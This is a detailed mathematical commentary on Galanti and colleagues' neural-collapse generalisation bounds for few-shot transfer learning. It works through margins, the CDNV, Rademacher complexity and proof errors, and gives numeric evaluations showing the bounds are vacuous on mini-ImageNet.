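In the proof, the loss on the training images is computed from simulated few-shot tasks. One such task uses $n$ randomly drawn images from the 600 of jellyfish and $n$ from the 600 of woks as shots, and classifies another jellyfish image with the two resulting centres.

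The doubling comes from the need to choose $\Delta$ after training, since a sensible margin depends on how far apart the centres are, which isn't known in advance. Lemmas 4 and 5 therefore have to hold for all margins. Galanti and colleagues first prove each lemma for a fixed list of margins, each half the one before, using a union bound over the list. In each lemma, they then round any other $\Delta$ up once, to the next margin on the list, which is at most $2\Delta$. Since the loss grows with the margin, $\ell_{2\Delta}$ is an upper bound.

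Covering the whole list barely loosens the bound, because the list's length enters only through the logarithm of a logarithm of $\Delta$. A finer list would therefore be better. If neighbouring margins differed by 10% instead of a factor of two, the final margin would be $1.21\Delta$ instead of $4\Delta$. The same limit in Lemma 6 would allow a $\Delta$ 3.3 times as large, and the terms with $1/\Delta$ would shrink by the same factor. The list would be about seven times as long, which hardly matters inside the logarithm.

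### Choosing $\Delta=0.025\Lambda$

Lemma 6 requires the final margin $4\Delta$ to be at most a tenth of the distance between the centres of every pair of source classes, so the closest pair sets the limit. If $\Lambda$ is the smallest distance between the empirical centres of any two source classes, the condition is $4\Delta\le0.1\Lambda$, or $\Delta\le0.025\Lambda$. The lemma's bound is the same for all margins up to this limit, while the complexity terms fall as $\Delta$ grows, so Galanti and colleagues use the largest value allowed.

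Substituting this value turns $1/\Delta$ into $40/\Lambda$, which is why $\Lambda$ appears in the denominator of the final bound. *few shot pretrained classifiers* (2026), an online summary of the work, describes $\Lambda$ as the worst-case separation between classes. With 64 source classes there are 2,016 distances between centres, and two similar dog breeds can determine the margin for all of them. If their centres are a tenth as far apart as those of the other pairs, the complexity terms are ten times as large as they would be without that pair. The average CDNV might barely reflect this small distance if both breeds form very tight clusters.

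Complete neural collapse would prevent this, since it makes all the distances equal. For 64 classes, $\Lambda$ would then be about 1.43 times the distance of each centre from their common mean. Galanti and colleagues saw $\Lambda$ increase significantly during training. The increase alone does not prove that the bound improves, because $\Lambda$ also grows if the network merely lengthens all its feature vectors. Longer vectors also raise the complexity measure, so lengthening them does not improve the bound.

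The limit of a tenth is convenient but not necessary. With exact centres, the triangle inequality and Chebyshev's inequality bound the loss by $4V/(1-\Delta/d)^2$, which is $4.9V$ when $\Delta$ is a tenth of the centre distance $d$ and $16V$ when it is half. This increase in $\Delta$ roughly triples the term with the CDNV and divides the complexity terms by five. The larger margin therefore gives the better bound when the complexity terms dominate.

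### What a larger margin does to the loss

The next table gives approximate values for the running example with Gaussian classes and exact centres, where the classifier's error is 2.3%. The second column is the margin error, the share of points that are not closer to their own centre by more than $\Delta$.

| Margin $\Delta$ | Margin error | Soft-margin loss | Factor $1/\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
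| 0.025 | 3.6% | 2.9% | 40 |
| 0.1 | 12% | 6.1% | 10 |
| 0.2 | 37% | 15% | 5 |
| 0.4 | 93% | 42% | 2.5 |

Raising the margin from 0.025 to 0.1 divides the complexity terms by four and increases the loss by about three percentage points. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.4 only halves them and increases the loss by 27 points.

It may seem odd that a margin of 0.4 fails for nearly all points when the centres are 1 apart. The reason is that the margin compares distances, not squared distances. The difference of the squared distances is still $d^2-2dX$, with $X$ the deviation along the joining line. To get the difference of the distances themselves, one has to divide by their sum:

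$$\lVert z-\mu_j\rVert-\lVert z-\mu_i\rVert=\frac{d^2-2dX}{\lVert z-\mu_j\rVert+\lVert z-\mu_i\rVert}.$$

A typical point in the example is 2 from its own centre and 2.24 from the other, so its margin is only 0.24. Variance that does not harm the classifier still increases the sum of these two distances and reduces the margin.

In the error-free case with 256 whitened features, $V$ is 63.75, and a point at the typical distance from its centre has a margin of only $0.062\,d$. At $\Delta=0.1\,d$, its soft-margin loss is 38%. A guarantee built on this loss therefore suits supervised features, whose variance shrinks in all directions, much better than self-supervised ones. A margin in squared distances would avoid this problem, but the slope would then depend on the maximum length of the feature vectors, because moving a centre slightly changes a squared distance in proportion to the distance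 itself.

### When the margin error is zero

In the earlier example of two circles of radius $R/2$ with centres $2R$ apart, the classifier makes no mistakes although the CDNV is $1/16$. Every point is $R/2$ from its own centre and at least $3R/2$ from the other. All points therefore have a margin of at least $R$, half the distance between the centres, and the margin error is zero for any $\Delta$ below $R$. Lemma 6 does not account for this, and even with unlimited shots its bound is still $12/16$, or 75%.

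Lemma 7 separates the spread of the test points from the errors of the estimated centres. Let $E_\Delta$ be the margin error with exact centres. If both estimated centres are within $\Delta/2$ of the true ones, they change the comparison by at most $\Delta$ in total. A point with a margin of more than $2\Delta$ under the exact centres then keeps a margin of more than $\Delta$. Hence

$$\mathbb E\,\ell_\Delta\le E_{2\Delta}+\Pr\!\left(\lVert e_i\rVert\ge\tfrac\Delta2\right)+\Pr\!\left(\lVert e_j\rVert\ge\tfrac\Delta2\right).$$

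The CDNV is now needed only for the last two probabilities, which tend to zero as the number of shots grows. For the circles, $E_{2\Delta}=0$ at $\Delta=R/2$, so the bound tends to zero instead of 75%.

Theorem 2 uses this idea throughout its proof. Its adjustable parameter $\phi$ sets the required margin as a fraction of $\Lambda$. The average margin error $E_{\phi\Lambda}$ on the source images replaces the CDNV as the main quantity, and anyone with the trained network can compute it by counting images. The starting margin is $\Delta=\phi\Lambda/8$ because the margin doubles twice in the main proof and once more in Lemma 7.

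Galanti and colleagues describe an extra factor of $1/\phi$ in the complexity terms, but with their own constants these terms need not be larger than in Theorem 1. At $\phi=0.2$, the starting margin equals the $0.025\Lambda$ of Theorem 1. If the source images have margins of half the smallest centre distance, as the two circles do, $\phi=0.5$ gives $\Delta=0.0625\Lambda$ and complexity terms 2.5 times smaller than in Theorem 1.

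### An error in the number of shots

The July 2023 version of the preprint bounds the two probabilities in Lemma 7 by

$$\frac{4d^2}{n^2\Delta^2}\left(V_{ij}+V_{ji}\right).$$

The $n^2$ is wrong. The average of $n$ independent shots has total variance $v_i/n$, so Chebyshev's inequality gives

$$\Pr\!\left(\lVert e_i\rVert\ge\tfrac\Delta2\right)\le\frac{4v_i}{n\Delta^2}=\frac{4d^2}{n\Delta^2}V_{ij}.$$

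In Appendix C, the proof of Lemma 7 divides the variance by $n^2$ at this step. It should divide by $n$, as the proof of Lemma 6 does a few pages earlier. The 2025 paper by Luthra and colleagues contains the same error.

An example shows that the lemma is false, not just its proof. Suppose that nearly all points of class $i$ have the same feature vector, and that all points of class $j$ share another one at a distance $d$. The remaining points of class $i$, a tiny fraction $\rho$, lie in the direction of class $j$ at a distance $nd$. If one of the $n$ shots is such an outlier, the average moves by $nd/n=d$ and lands on the centre of class $j$. Every ordinary test point is then equally far from both centres, so its loss is 1. This happens with probability about $n\rho$.

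The outliers give class $i$ a variance of about $\rho n^2d^2$, so $V_{ij}\approx\rho n^2$. At $\Delta=d/4$, the lemma's term is

$$\frac{4\cdot16}{n^2}\,\rho n^2=64\rho .$$

The margin error adds only $\rho$, for test points that are themselves outliers. With 1,000 shots and one outlier in a million points, the true loss is about 0.1%, but the lemma's upper bound is 0.0065%. The corrected term is $64n\rho$, or 6.4%, which is above the true loss.

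At $\Delta=d/4$, the example contradicts the lemma when there are more than 64 shots. With a margin just below $d/2$, the factor of 64 drops to about 16, and 17 shots are enough for a contradiction. The example does not refute the lemma for one to five shots, but the published proof does not establish it for two or more shots.

### What changes in Theorems 2 and 3

Theorem 2 still holds, but with a weaker dependence on the number of shots. When all centre distances are equal, the CDNV is multiplied by $32/(\phi^2n)$ instead of $32/(\phi^2n^2)$, before the constants that both theorems share. At $\phi=0.5$ and five shots, this factor is 25.6 instead of 5.1. Since 25.6 is less than half the factor of 54.4 from Lemma 6, the theorem remains an improvement if few source images fall short of the required margin.

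For the two circles, the corrected version of Lemma 7 bounds the loss by $8/n$, which drops below 50% only after 16 shots. Yet the classifier makes no mistakes even with one shot, because any estimated centre lies inside its class's circle, so a test point is at most $R$ from its own class's estimated centre and at least $R$ from the other's. Chebyshev's inequality cannot show this, because it uses the variance of the points but not the fact that they all lie within $R/2$ of the centre.

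Correcting the variance weakens Theorem 3 more. The theorem concerns classes that spread equally in all directions, and when the centre distances are equal, the preprint's bound multiplies the CDNV by a factor of order $1/p+1/n$. The proof sets $\Delta=\Lambda/\sqrt n$. With the correct variance, the $n$ in this choice cancels the $n$ from averaging, so the centre errors contribute a term that stays constant as the number of shots grows. Within the lemma, the best fix is a margin proportional to $\Lambda/n^{1/4}$, which gives a factor of order $1/p+1/\sqrt n$.

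The original choice of margin has two further problems. First, Lemma 7 requires the final margin $4\Delta$ to be at most a quarter of the distance between class centres, so the closest pair of classes needs at least 256 shots. Second, the complexity terms should contain the factor $1/\Delta=\sqrt n/\Lambda$, but the printed theorem has only $1/\Lambda$.

The second half of Lemma 6 still gives the faster rate of $1/p+1/n$ for the same symmetric classes, using the correct variance, but it needs a much smaller margin. The lemma requires $\Delta\le0.1\,d/p$, although its proof works up to $0.1\,d/\sqrt p$. With 256 features, even the larger limit is 16 times smaller than the margin for general classes, and the complexity terms are 16 times larger.

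In a 2026 account of the journal version, Galanti presents a bound like that of Lemma 6, with the centre errors correctly shrinking as $1/n$. The account does not mention Lemma 7 or Theorems 2 and 3, so it is unclear whether the journal version corrects them. The faulty step does not affect Theorem 1, whose proof uses only Lemma 6.

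## From source classes to unseen classes

Anyone with the trained network can compute the soft-margin loss on the source images. Turning that loss into a guarantee about unseen classes, such as lions and school buses, requires two generalisations. The first is from 600 photographs of jellyfish to all photographs of jellyfish, and the second is from 64 source classes to every class that might come up later.

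### Classes as data points

In ordinary learning theory, the data points are single examples, such as images. Galanti and colleagues (2021) instead treat a whole class, meaning its distribution over images, as one data point. The 64 source classes of mini-ImageNet are then a sample of size 64 from a population of classes $\mathcal D$, and a new class such as lion is another draw from it. The network is trained on only 600 images from the jellyfish distribution, not the full distribution, and the same is true of the other source classes, so each data point comes with some noise.

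More images per class reduce that noise but add no data points. Galanti illustrates this with an extreme case: if each class consisted of copies of a single image, further copies would reveal nothing about new classes. The same holds for realistic data. Suppose that a classifier's true error rate varies between classes with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and that single test results within a class vary with a standard deviation of 40 points. The average over $\ell$ classes with $m$ images each then has variance

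$$\frac{0.1^2}{\ell}+\frac{0.4^2}{\ell m}.$$

With 64 classes of 600 images each, the typical error of this average is 1.27 points. Unlimited images of the same classes would lower it only to 1.25, while using 128 classes with the same total of 38,400 images would lower it to 0.91.

### One class in many pairs

The loss compares two classes at a time, so we have to generalise from an average over all $\ell(\ell-1)$ ordered pairs of source classes. Mini-ImageNet's 4,032 pairs are not independent, because many of them share a class. Jellyfish occurs in 126 of them, and if the network handles jellyfish badly, all 126 losses go up together. Inequalities for sums of independent terms therefore do not apply directly.

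Galanti and colleagues use an inequality that Maurer and Pontil proved in 2019, which covers functions of independent variables that are not simple sums. For each source class $c$, draw one test image and $n$ shots. Let $z_c$ contain the feature vector of the test image and the centre estimated from the shots. Let $A$ be the average soft-margin loss over all pairs of these classes. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every feature map in the family satisfies

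$$\mathbb E[A]\le A+2\sqrt{2\pi\ln\ell}\,(2M+J)\,R+K\sqrt{\ell\ln(1/\delta)} .$$

$R$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how wide a range of feature maps training can produce. The other three quantities measure how much a single class can influence $A$.

| Quantity | Meaning | Ordinary average | Average over pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $K$ | largest change in $A$ from replacing one class | $1/\ell$ | $2/\ell$ |
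| $M$ | largest change in $A$ per unit of change in one $z_c$ | $1/(\Delta\ell)$ | $(2+\sqrt2)/(\Delta\ell)$ |
| $J$ | $\ell$ times the largest effect, per unit of change in one $z_c$, that depends on a second class | 0 | $4\sqrt2/(\Delta(\ell-1))$ |

$J$ accounts for the overlap between pairs. Two classes appear together in only two ordered pairs, so their joint effect on $A$ is of order $1/\ell^2$, and $J$ shrinks as fast as $M$. The overlap therefore worsens the bound by a constant factor but doesn't change the rate.

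Replacing the jellyfish class affects 126 of the 4,032 losses, each by at most 1, so their average changes by at most $2/64$. This gives $K=2/\ell$ for $\ell$ classes. For a feature map fixed in advance, $R$ is zero and only the last term remains, which is 43 percentage points for 64 classes and $\delta=0.05$. Reducing it to 5 points requires about 4,800 classes. Galanti and colleagues bound $K$ using the slope of the loss instead of its range, which makes their value of $K$ more than 100 times as large at the margin of Theorem 1.

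### How freely training can choose the feature map

To define $R$, give every coordinate of every $z_c$ a random sign, and find the feature map whose vectors agree best with the signs:

$$R=\mathbb E_\varepsilon\Big[\sup_{f}\sum_{c=1}^{\ell}\langle\varepsilon_c,z_c\rangle\Big],$$

where each $\varepsilon_c$ is a vector of independent random signs. This is the same idea as in the classical bound, but without dividing by the number of examples. A single map cannot adapt to the signs, so its products average to zero. If the family could produce any vectors of bounded length, $R$ would grow in proportion to $\ell$, and more classes would not help.

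For networks with bounded weights, $R$ grows only like $\sqrt\ell$. The simplest case is a linear map with one output, $f(x)=\langle w,x\rangle$, where $w$ has length at most $\alpha$ and inputs have length at most $B$. With one input $x_c$ per class, the supremum is reached when $w$ points along $\sum_c\varepsilon_c x_c$, and it equals $\alpha\lVert\sum_c\varepsilon_c x_c\rVert$. Its average over the random signs is at most $\alpha B\sqrt\ell$, because the signs make the inputs largely cancel.

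For deep networks, Galanti and colleagues measure size by

$$\mathcal C(f)=\prod_{r=1}^{q}\lVert W_r\rVert_F ,$$

where $W_r$ is the weight matrix of layer $r$, $q$ is the number of layers, and the Frobenius norm $\lVert W_r\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The network applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, between layers. No such network can stretch a distance by more than $\mathcal C(f)$. The measure can greatly overstate the stretching, however, since a layer that passes 256 numbers on unchanged has a norm of 16. Golowich and colleagues showed in 2017 how to handle depth without a further factor that grows exponentially, and their argument gives

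$$R\le2\,\mathcal C B\sqrt{2\ell\,(q\ln2+\ln p)}$$

for all networks with $\mathcal C(f)\le\mathcal C$.

Since $M$ and $J$ shrink like $1/\ell$ while $R$ grows like $\sqrt\ell$, their product shrinks like $1/\sqrt\ell$. Together with the factor $k-1$ for the number of rival classes, this gives Lemma 4. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the source classes, all feature maps and all margins satisfy

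$$\mathcal L(f)\le(k-1)\left(\bar\ell_{2\Delta}+\delta^2+\frac{s}{\sqrt\ell}\Big[16.5\sqrt{\ln T}+355\sqrt{(q\ln2+\ln p)\ln\ell}\Big]\right).$$

Here $\bar\ell_{2\Delta}$ is the average soft-margin loss with margin $2\Delta$ over all ordered pairs of source distributions, and

$$s=\frac{B\lceil\mathcal C(f)\rceil}{\Delta},\qquad T=\frac{\sqrt3\,(\lceil\mathcal C(f)\rceil+1)(|\ln(\Delta/B)|+2)}{\delta}.$$

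The term with $T$ pays for letting the bound hold at every network size and margin.

The proof contains two slips, neither of which affects the rate. The first is in the step that uses Markov's inequality to turn a bound for one random test image and one set of shots per class into a statement about the classes themselves. This step adds $\delta$, not the printed $\delta^2$. Starting from a failure probability of $\delta^3$ instead of $\delta^2$ recovers the printed term and changes only a logarithm. The second slip is that $\ln\ell$ should be $\ln(2p\ell)$, because the step behind it depends on the number of coordinates. The constant 355 is still large enough for mini-ImageNet with 256 features, where the calculation needs only about 284.

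### From images to source classes

Lemma 4 still contains the true source distributions $\tilde P_i$. Lemma 5 replaces them with the training images $\tilde S_i$, one pair of classes at a time. It applies the same inequality, but now the data points are images, and the average runs over all the few-shot tasks that one can simulate from the $m$ images of each class. For $n\le\sqrt m$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

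$$\ell_\Delta(f;\tilde P_i,\tilde P_j)\le\frac{4m}{m-n}\,\ell_{2\Delta}(f;\tilde S_i,\tilde S_j)+\frac{16\lceil\mathcal C(f)\rceil B\sqrt m\,(2n+4)^2}{(m-n)\Delta}\sqrt{\pi(q\ln2+\ln p)\ln(2m)}+\dots$$

The omitted term again comes from making the bound hold for all network sizes and margins. For $m$ much larger than $n$, the complexity term is of order $n^2/\sqrt m$.

The factor 4 comes from repeated images. The simulated tasks draw shots with replacement, so the same jellyfish photograph can appear twice among five shots. With fresh photographs from a continuous distribution, this has probability zero. The proof therefore keeps only the tasks without repeats and divides by their share of all tasks. As in the birthday problem, repeats are unlikely until $n$ approaches $\sqrt m$, so the proof requires $n\le\sqrt m$, which allows up to 24 shots for 600 images. The worst case under this condition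 gives the factor 4. With five shots from 600 images, about 96% of tasks have no repeats in either class and do not reuse the test image as a shot. The leading factor could therefore be 1.04, which would make the CDNV term in the final bound nearly four times smaller.

The growth with $n^2$ looks wrong, since more shots should make classification easier. Galanti and colleagues say it is probably an artefact of the proof and doesn't matter for the small numbers of shots they consider. The $n^2$ comes from $J$, which here measures how the effect of one image depends on another. When both images are shots of the same class, each has a weight of only $1/n$ in the estimated centre. The published sum omits this weight in one place, giving $4n(n-1)$ instead of $4(n-1)$. The proof also loses a constant factor when it assembles $J$. Correcting both errors replaces $(2n+4)^2$ with $\sqrt2\,(20n+4)$,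 which grows only linearly. At five shots this is 147 instead of 196, and at twenty it is 571 instead of 1,936.

### Smaller constants from disjoint groups

An older technique of Hoeffding's avoids the overlap between pairs. Putting the 64 classes in random order and pairing off neighbours gives 32 pairs that share no classes and are therefore independent. Averaging the mean over these 32 pairs across all orders gives the average over all 4,032 pairs, so a bound on the expected deviation for 32 independent pairs also holds for the full average.

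The same method works for images. We can split the 600 images of the test class into 100 groups of six, each with one test image and five shots, and add five shots from the rival class to each group. This gives 100 independent tasks. The rate becomes $\sqrt{n/m}$, so most of the growth with $n$ was an artefact.

The table shows the number that multiplies $\mathcal C(f)B\sqrt{q\ln2+\ln p}/\Delta$ in each lemma. The last column comes from a short calculation that is not in the published papers. The calculation uses the same limit on network complexity and a standard inequality for Lipschitz functions of vectors.

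| Step | Published lemma | Disjoint groups |
|---|---|---|
| Classes: $\ell=64$ | 90 | 5.2 |
| Images: $m=600$, $n=5$ | 609 | 2.9 |

The bound is vacuous for mini-ImageNet even with the smaller constants. Feature vectors have length at most $\mathcal C(f)B$, so any two centres are at most $2\mathcal C(f)B$ apart. At the margin of Theorem 1, $\mathcal C(f)B/\Delta$ is therefore at least 20, and the class term alone exceeds 100, or 10,000%.

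### Why the first version failed

The 2021 argument tried to show that the CDNV itself carries over to new classes. Galanti and colleagues did this in two propositions. Proposition 1 goes from images to source classes:

$$V(\tilde P_i,\tilde P_j)\le\big(V(\tilde S_i,\tilde S_j)+b\big)(1+a)^2 .$$

Here $a$ is the allowance for error in the two empirical centres, relative to the distance between the true ones, and $b$ is the allowance for error in the variances, relative to the squared distance between the empirical centres. Both shrink as $m$ grows. Proposition 2 then bounds the expected CDNV of two new classes by the average over source classes, plus terms that shrink like $1/\sqrt\ell$ but contain $1/\lambda^2$ and $1/\lambda^3$, where $\lambda$ is the smallest distance between two class centres over all pairs of classes in the population and all feature maps that training might have chosen.

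One obstacle is that the expected CDNV can be infinite even when the error is tiny. Suppose the features are single numbers, the class centres are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, and each class is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.001. Two random classes are nearly always far apart compared with their spread, and the two-class error with exact centres is about 0.16%. But the CDNV is proportional to $1/d^2$, where $d$ is the distance between the two centres, and its average diverges because very small distances are not rare enough to keep it finite.

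The expected CDNV can be finite when the population has infinitely many classes and the features are bounded, although Galanti and colleagues (2022) state that it is always infinite in this setting. For example, if the class centres are spread uniformly over a cube in three or more dimensions, close pairs are rare enough for the average of $1/d^2$ to be finite, where $d$ is the distance between two centres. Proposition 2 still fails in this case, because its $\lambda$ is zero.

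The other obstacle is that $\lambda$ covers every candidate feature map, including ones that training would never choose. A network with all weights zero maps every image to the same point. If the candidates include this network, $\lambda$ is zero and the bound is infinite, however well the trained map separates the classes. *Improved Generalization Bounds for Transfer Learning via Neural Collapse* (Galanti, György and Hutter, 2022), a workshop paper, describes the first analysis as relying on "several unrealistic assumptions".

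The fix was to prove the generalisation bound for the bounded soft-margin loss instead of the CDNV, so that rare pairs of nearly coincident classes add little to the average. The CDNV appears only in the last step, where it is computed on the training images under the trained map. Its average there is over finitely many pairs of classes, so it is finite unless two empirical class centres coincide exactly.

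A weaker form of the problem remains, because the margin in Theorem 1 depends on the smallest centre distance $\Lambda$, which shrinks as classes are added. For centres spread uniformly over a line, doubling the number of classes divides the expected $\Lambda$ by about four but multiplies $\sqrt\ell$ by only 1.4, so the term $1/(\Lambda\sqrt\ell)$ grows. In $p$ dimensions, $\Lambda$ typically shrinks like $\ell^{-2/p}$, so the term falls only if $p > 4$.

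Lemmas 4 and 5 allow other choices of margin. One can fix a larger $\Delta$, count every pair of centres closer than $40\Delta$ as a complete failure, and apply the CDNV bound to the other pairs. If two dog breeds are the only close pair among 64 classes, this adds $1/2{,}016$, or 0.05 percentage points, to the average loss, and the breeds no longer determine the margin for the other classes.

### When the source class is "dog"

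Everything so far assumes that source classes and new classes come from the same population. Suppose instead that the source classes are coarse, such as dog, bus and guitar, and the new classes are breeds of dog. Cross-entropy training rewards the network for recognising dogs but not for telling dalmatians from bulldogs. Under perfect collapse, all dogs have the same feature vector, so the centres of all breeds coincide and no classifier that uses these features can beat guessing.

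Lemma 5 does not help here because, with enough images, it extends the clustering of the training dogs to new photographs of dogs, including those of the breeds in question. As the collapse generalises better within the source class, less information remains about its subclasses.

Imperfect collapse need not have this effect. Suppose that dogs consist of two equally frequent breeds whose centres are $b$ apart, and that each breed has variance $w$. The variance of the whole dog class is $v=w+b^2/4$, so the CDNV between the breeds is

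$$\frac w{b^2}=\frac v{b^2}-\frac14 .$$

Suppose the dog and bus centres are 1 apart and $v=0.01$, so the CDNV between dogs and buses is 0.01. If the difference between breeds accounts for 80% of the variance among dogs, the CDNV between breeds is 0.0625, and a nearest-centre classifier separates them well. If it accounts for 5%, the CDNV between breeds is 4.75, and the variance bounds give no useful guarantee. The source CDNV is 0.01 in both cases, so we cannot tell from it whether the breeds remain separable.

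Theorem 1 remains true, but its assumption fails in this example. A population of classes that includes "dog" but not "dalmatian" gives no information about dalmatians. Adding breeds to the population would not restore neural collapse, because a dalmatian would then belong to two classes, and Galanti and colleagues note that collapse requires classes that do not overlap.

### New classes from a shifted population

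Galanti writes that there is no reason for the theorem to apply when the new classes come from a different population than the source classes, and neither the 2021 nor the 2022 paper bounds the effect of such a shift. A simple bound follows from the definition of the transfer error. Suppose that each new class comes independently from the original population with probability $1-\tau$ and from an unknown population otherwise. All $k$ classes in a task come from the original population with probability $(1-\tau)^k$, and in any other task the shift can raise the error by at most 100 percentage points. The transfer error therefore rises by at most $1-(1-\tau)^k$, which is 9.6 percentage points for five classes and $\tau=2\%$.

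A shift can also change how often classes occur without adding any from outside the original population. If no class becomes more than $r$ times as frequent, no pair becomes more than $r^2$ times as frequent, so the two-class error grows by a factor of at most $r^2$. Suppose that dog breeds make up 12% of the population and the new tasks contain only breeds. Then $r$ is 8.3 and $r^2$ is 69, so an average two-class error of 0.5% could become a 35% error between breeds if all the classifier's mistakes are between breeds. In the example with "dog" as the source class, breeds have frequency zero in the original population, so $r$ is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

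Results on two benchmarks built from the same 100 classes of CIFAR-100 suggest how much the split between source and new classes matters. CIFAR-FS divides the classes at random, as the theory assumes. FC-100 divides them by superclass, with source classes from 12 superclasses and new classes from four others. With ridge regression on frozen features, Galanti and colleagues reached 82.9% five-shot accuracy on CIFAR-FS and 56.9% on FC-100. The shift between source and new classes may not explain the whole gap, because any five classes from four superclasses include at least two from the same one, which would probably make the FC-100 tasks harder even for a network trained on a random split.

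## The complete bound in numbers

Theorem 1 of Galanti and colleagues combines the union bound over rival classes, the margin and the two generalisation steps into one inequality. The constants below come from the July 2023 preprint. In a 2026 account of the journal version, Galanti gives a bound of the same form but omits the constants.

Let $\hat V$ be the average CDNV over all ordered pairs of source classes, measured on their training images. As before, $q$ is the depth of the network, $\mathcal C(f)$ the product of its layers' Frobenius norms, $B$ the largest length of an input and $\Lambda$ the smallest distance between two source centres. Write

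$$\gamma=\frac{\lceil\mathcal C(f)\rceil B}{\Lambda},\qquad H=q\ln2+\ln p,\qquad \kappa=\frac m{m-n}.$$

If $n\le\sqrt m$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the source classes and their images, every feature map in the family satisfies

$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal L(f)\le(k-1)\Big[&\kappa\Big(48+\frac{848}n\Big)\hat V+\kappa\delta^2\\&+\frac{\gamma\kappa}{\sqrt m}\Big(320\,(2n+4)^2\sqrt{\pi H\ln(2m)}+640\sqrt{2\ln T_1}\Big)\\&+\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt\ell}\Big(14{,}200\sqrt{H\ln\ell}+660\sqrt{\ln T_2}\Big)\Big].\end{aligned}$$

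$T_1$ and $T_2$ make the bound hold for all network sizes and margins at once. With $g=(\lceil\mathcal C(f)\rceil+1)\,(|\ln(\Lambda/40B)|+2)$, they are $T_1=6\ell^2g^2/\delta$ and $T_2=2\sqrt3\,g/\delta$.

The first line contains a measure of how the source images cluster and a small allowance for unlucky data. The second line accounts for the step from source images to source classes, and the third for the step from source classes to new ones. Both of these lines have a complexity term, which reflects how freely training could choose the feature map, and a confidence term, which covers the chance of an unrepresentative sample.

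| Term | New classes $k$ | Shots $n$ | Source classes $\ell$ | Images per class $m$ | Centre distance $\Lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDNV | $k-1$ | $48+848/n$ | no direct effect | almost none | no direct effect |
| Allowance $\delta^2$ | $k-1$ | almost none | none | almost none | none |
| Image complexity | $k-1$ | $(2n+4)^2$ | none | $\sqrt{\ln(2m)/m}$ | $1/\Lambda$ |
| Image confidence | $k-1$ | almost none | grows like $\sqrt{\ln\ell}$ | $1/\sqrt m$ | about $1/\Lambda$ |
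| Class complexity | $k-1$ | none | $\sqrt{\ln\ell/\ell}$ | none | $1/\Lambda$ |
| Class confidence | $k-1$ | none | $1/\sqrt\ell$ | none | about $1/\Lambda$ |

Galanti and colleagues do not evaluate the bound numerically. The calculations that follow are not in their paper.

### How small the source CDNV must be

In a five-class task with five shots, the CDNV term is $4\times217.6=870$ times $\hat V$, so it is below 1 (100% error) only if the source CDNV is below about 0.0011. The distance from a typical image to its own class centre must then be less than about 3.4% of the distance between two class centres. With one shot, the factor is 3,584, the CDNV limit is 0.0003 and the distance limit is 1.7%. For the term to be below 80%, the error rate of random guessing, the CDNV limits must be a fifth smaller.

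The 2021 bound multiplied the CDNV of the new classes by only 76.8 in the five-shot case. Much of the increase to 870 is avoidable. The factor of 4 for repeated images could be 1.04, and the short proof of Lemma 6 gives $11.1+88.9/n$ instead of $12+212/n$. Together these changes reduce the multiplier to about 120, so a source CDNV below 0.008 would be enough.

### The complexity terms

The remaining terms depend on $\gamma$, which compares the network's norm with the distance between centres. Since two centres are at most $2\,\mathcal C(f)B$ apart, $\gamma$ is at least ½. The next table uses $\gamma=½$, the most favourable value, with five shots and $\delta=0.05$. Its second column describes mini-ImageNet with a 28-layer network, and its third describes a setting with only two new classes and a much larger source dataset.

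| Term | $k=5$, $\ell=64$, $m=600$, $q=28$, $p=256$ | $k=2$, $\ell=1{,}000$, $m=1{,}000$, $q=50$, $p=2{,}048$ |
|---|---|---|
| CDNV, if $\hat V=0.01$ | 8.8 | 2.2 |
| Allowance $\delta^2$ | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| Image complexity | 122,000 | 32,000 |
| Image confidence | 310 | 69 |
| Class complexity | 36,000 | 3,800 |
| Class confidence | 420 | 27 |

The bound is vacuous in both cases, exceeding 1 by a factor of tens of thousands. In the larger example, the class complexity term alone falls below 1 only at about $5\times10^{10}$ source classes, and the image complexity term only at about four trillion images per class.

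Extra shots make the bound worse. Going from one shot to five reduces the CDNV term but multiplies $(2n+4)^2$ by more than five. For mini-ImageNet, the whole bound rises from about 59,000 to 159,000.

The constant 14,200 is the main reason the class term is so large at $\gamma=½$. If the constant were 1, the term would be 0.27 in the larger example. The constant is the product of 40, from the margin $\Delta=0.025\Lambda$, and 355, from the inequality for averages over pairs. A factor of 2 in the 355 comes from replacing $\ell-1$ with $\ell/2$ in a denominator, which is necessary only for two source classes.

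### Why the norm makes matters worse

Real networks have a $\gamma$ much larger than ½, because the Frobenius norm overstates how much each layer can stretch its input, and these overstatements multiply across layers. For example, if 50 layers each pass 256 numbers on unchanged, $\mathcal C(f)=16^{50}\approx10^{60}$.

Convolutions add to the problem because they apply the same filter weights at every position of the image. When a filter that moves one pixel at a time over an 84-by-84 image is written as a matrix, each weight appears about 7,000 times, so the matrix's Frobenius norm is about 84 times the filter's. The theorem also assumes a network that only alternates weight matrices and ReLU functions. The wide residual networks in the experiments of Galanti and colleagues have shortcut connections and normalisation layers too, so one would have to rewrite them in this form before applying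 the theorem.

Complete neural collapse, which the theory treats as the ideal case, also makes $\gamma$ grow with the number of source classes $\ell$. Suppose all inputs from a class equal the same unit vector, the vectors for different classes are perpendicular, and a single layer leaves them unchanged. The class centres are then $\sqrt2$ apart and $B=1$, but the layer's norm is $\sqrt\ell$, so $\gamma$ is at least $\sqrt{\ell/2}$.

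Other networks cannot do noticeably better. Put the $\ell$ centres, measured from their common mean, into the columns of a matrix. If all distances equal $\Lambda$, this matrix has $\ell-1$ singular values of $\Lambda/\sqrt2$. It is also the product of the last weight matrix and the centred class means of that layer's inputs, which limits the sum of the singular values to $\mathcal C(f)B\sqrt\ell$. Hence

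$$\gamma\;\ge\;\frac{\mathcal C(f)B}{\Lambda}\;\ge\;\frac{\ell-1}{\sqrt{2\ell}} .$$

For 1,000 source classes, $\gamma$ is 22 instead of ½, and the class complexity term rises from 3,800 to about 171,000. Since $\gamma$ now grows like $\sqrt\ell$, it cancels the $1/\sqrt\ell$ in the theorem, so adding source classes does not reduce the term.

The printed terms are also too small, because the proof's upper bound on the Rademacher complexity $R$ contains an error. The proof assumes that a last layer of limited Frobenius norm agrees best with random signs when all its weight is in one row, but spreading the weight over all $p$ rows gives greater agreement. For one input of length 1 and one linear layer of norm 1, the best agreement is $\sqrt p$, or 16 for 256 features, but the formula gives an upper bound of only 3.5.

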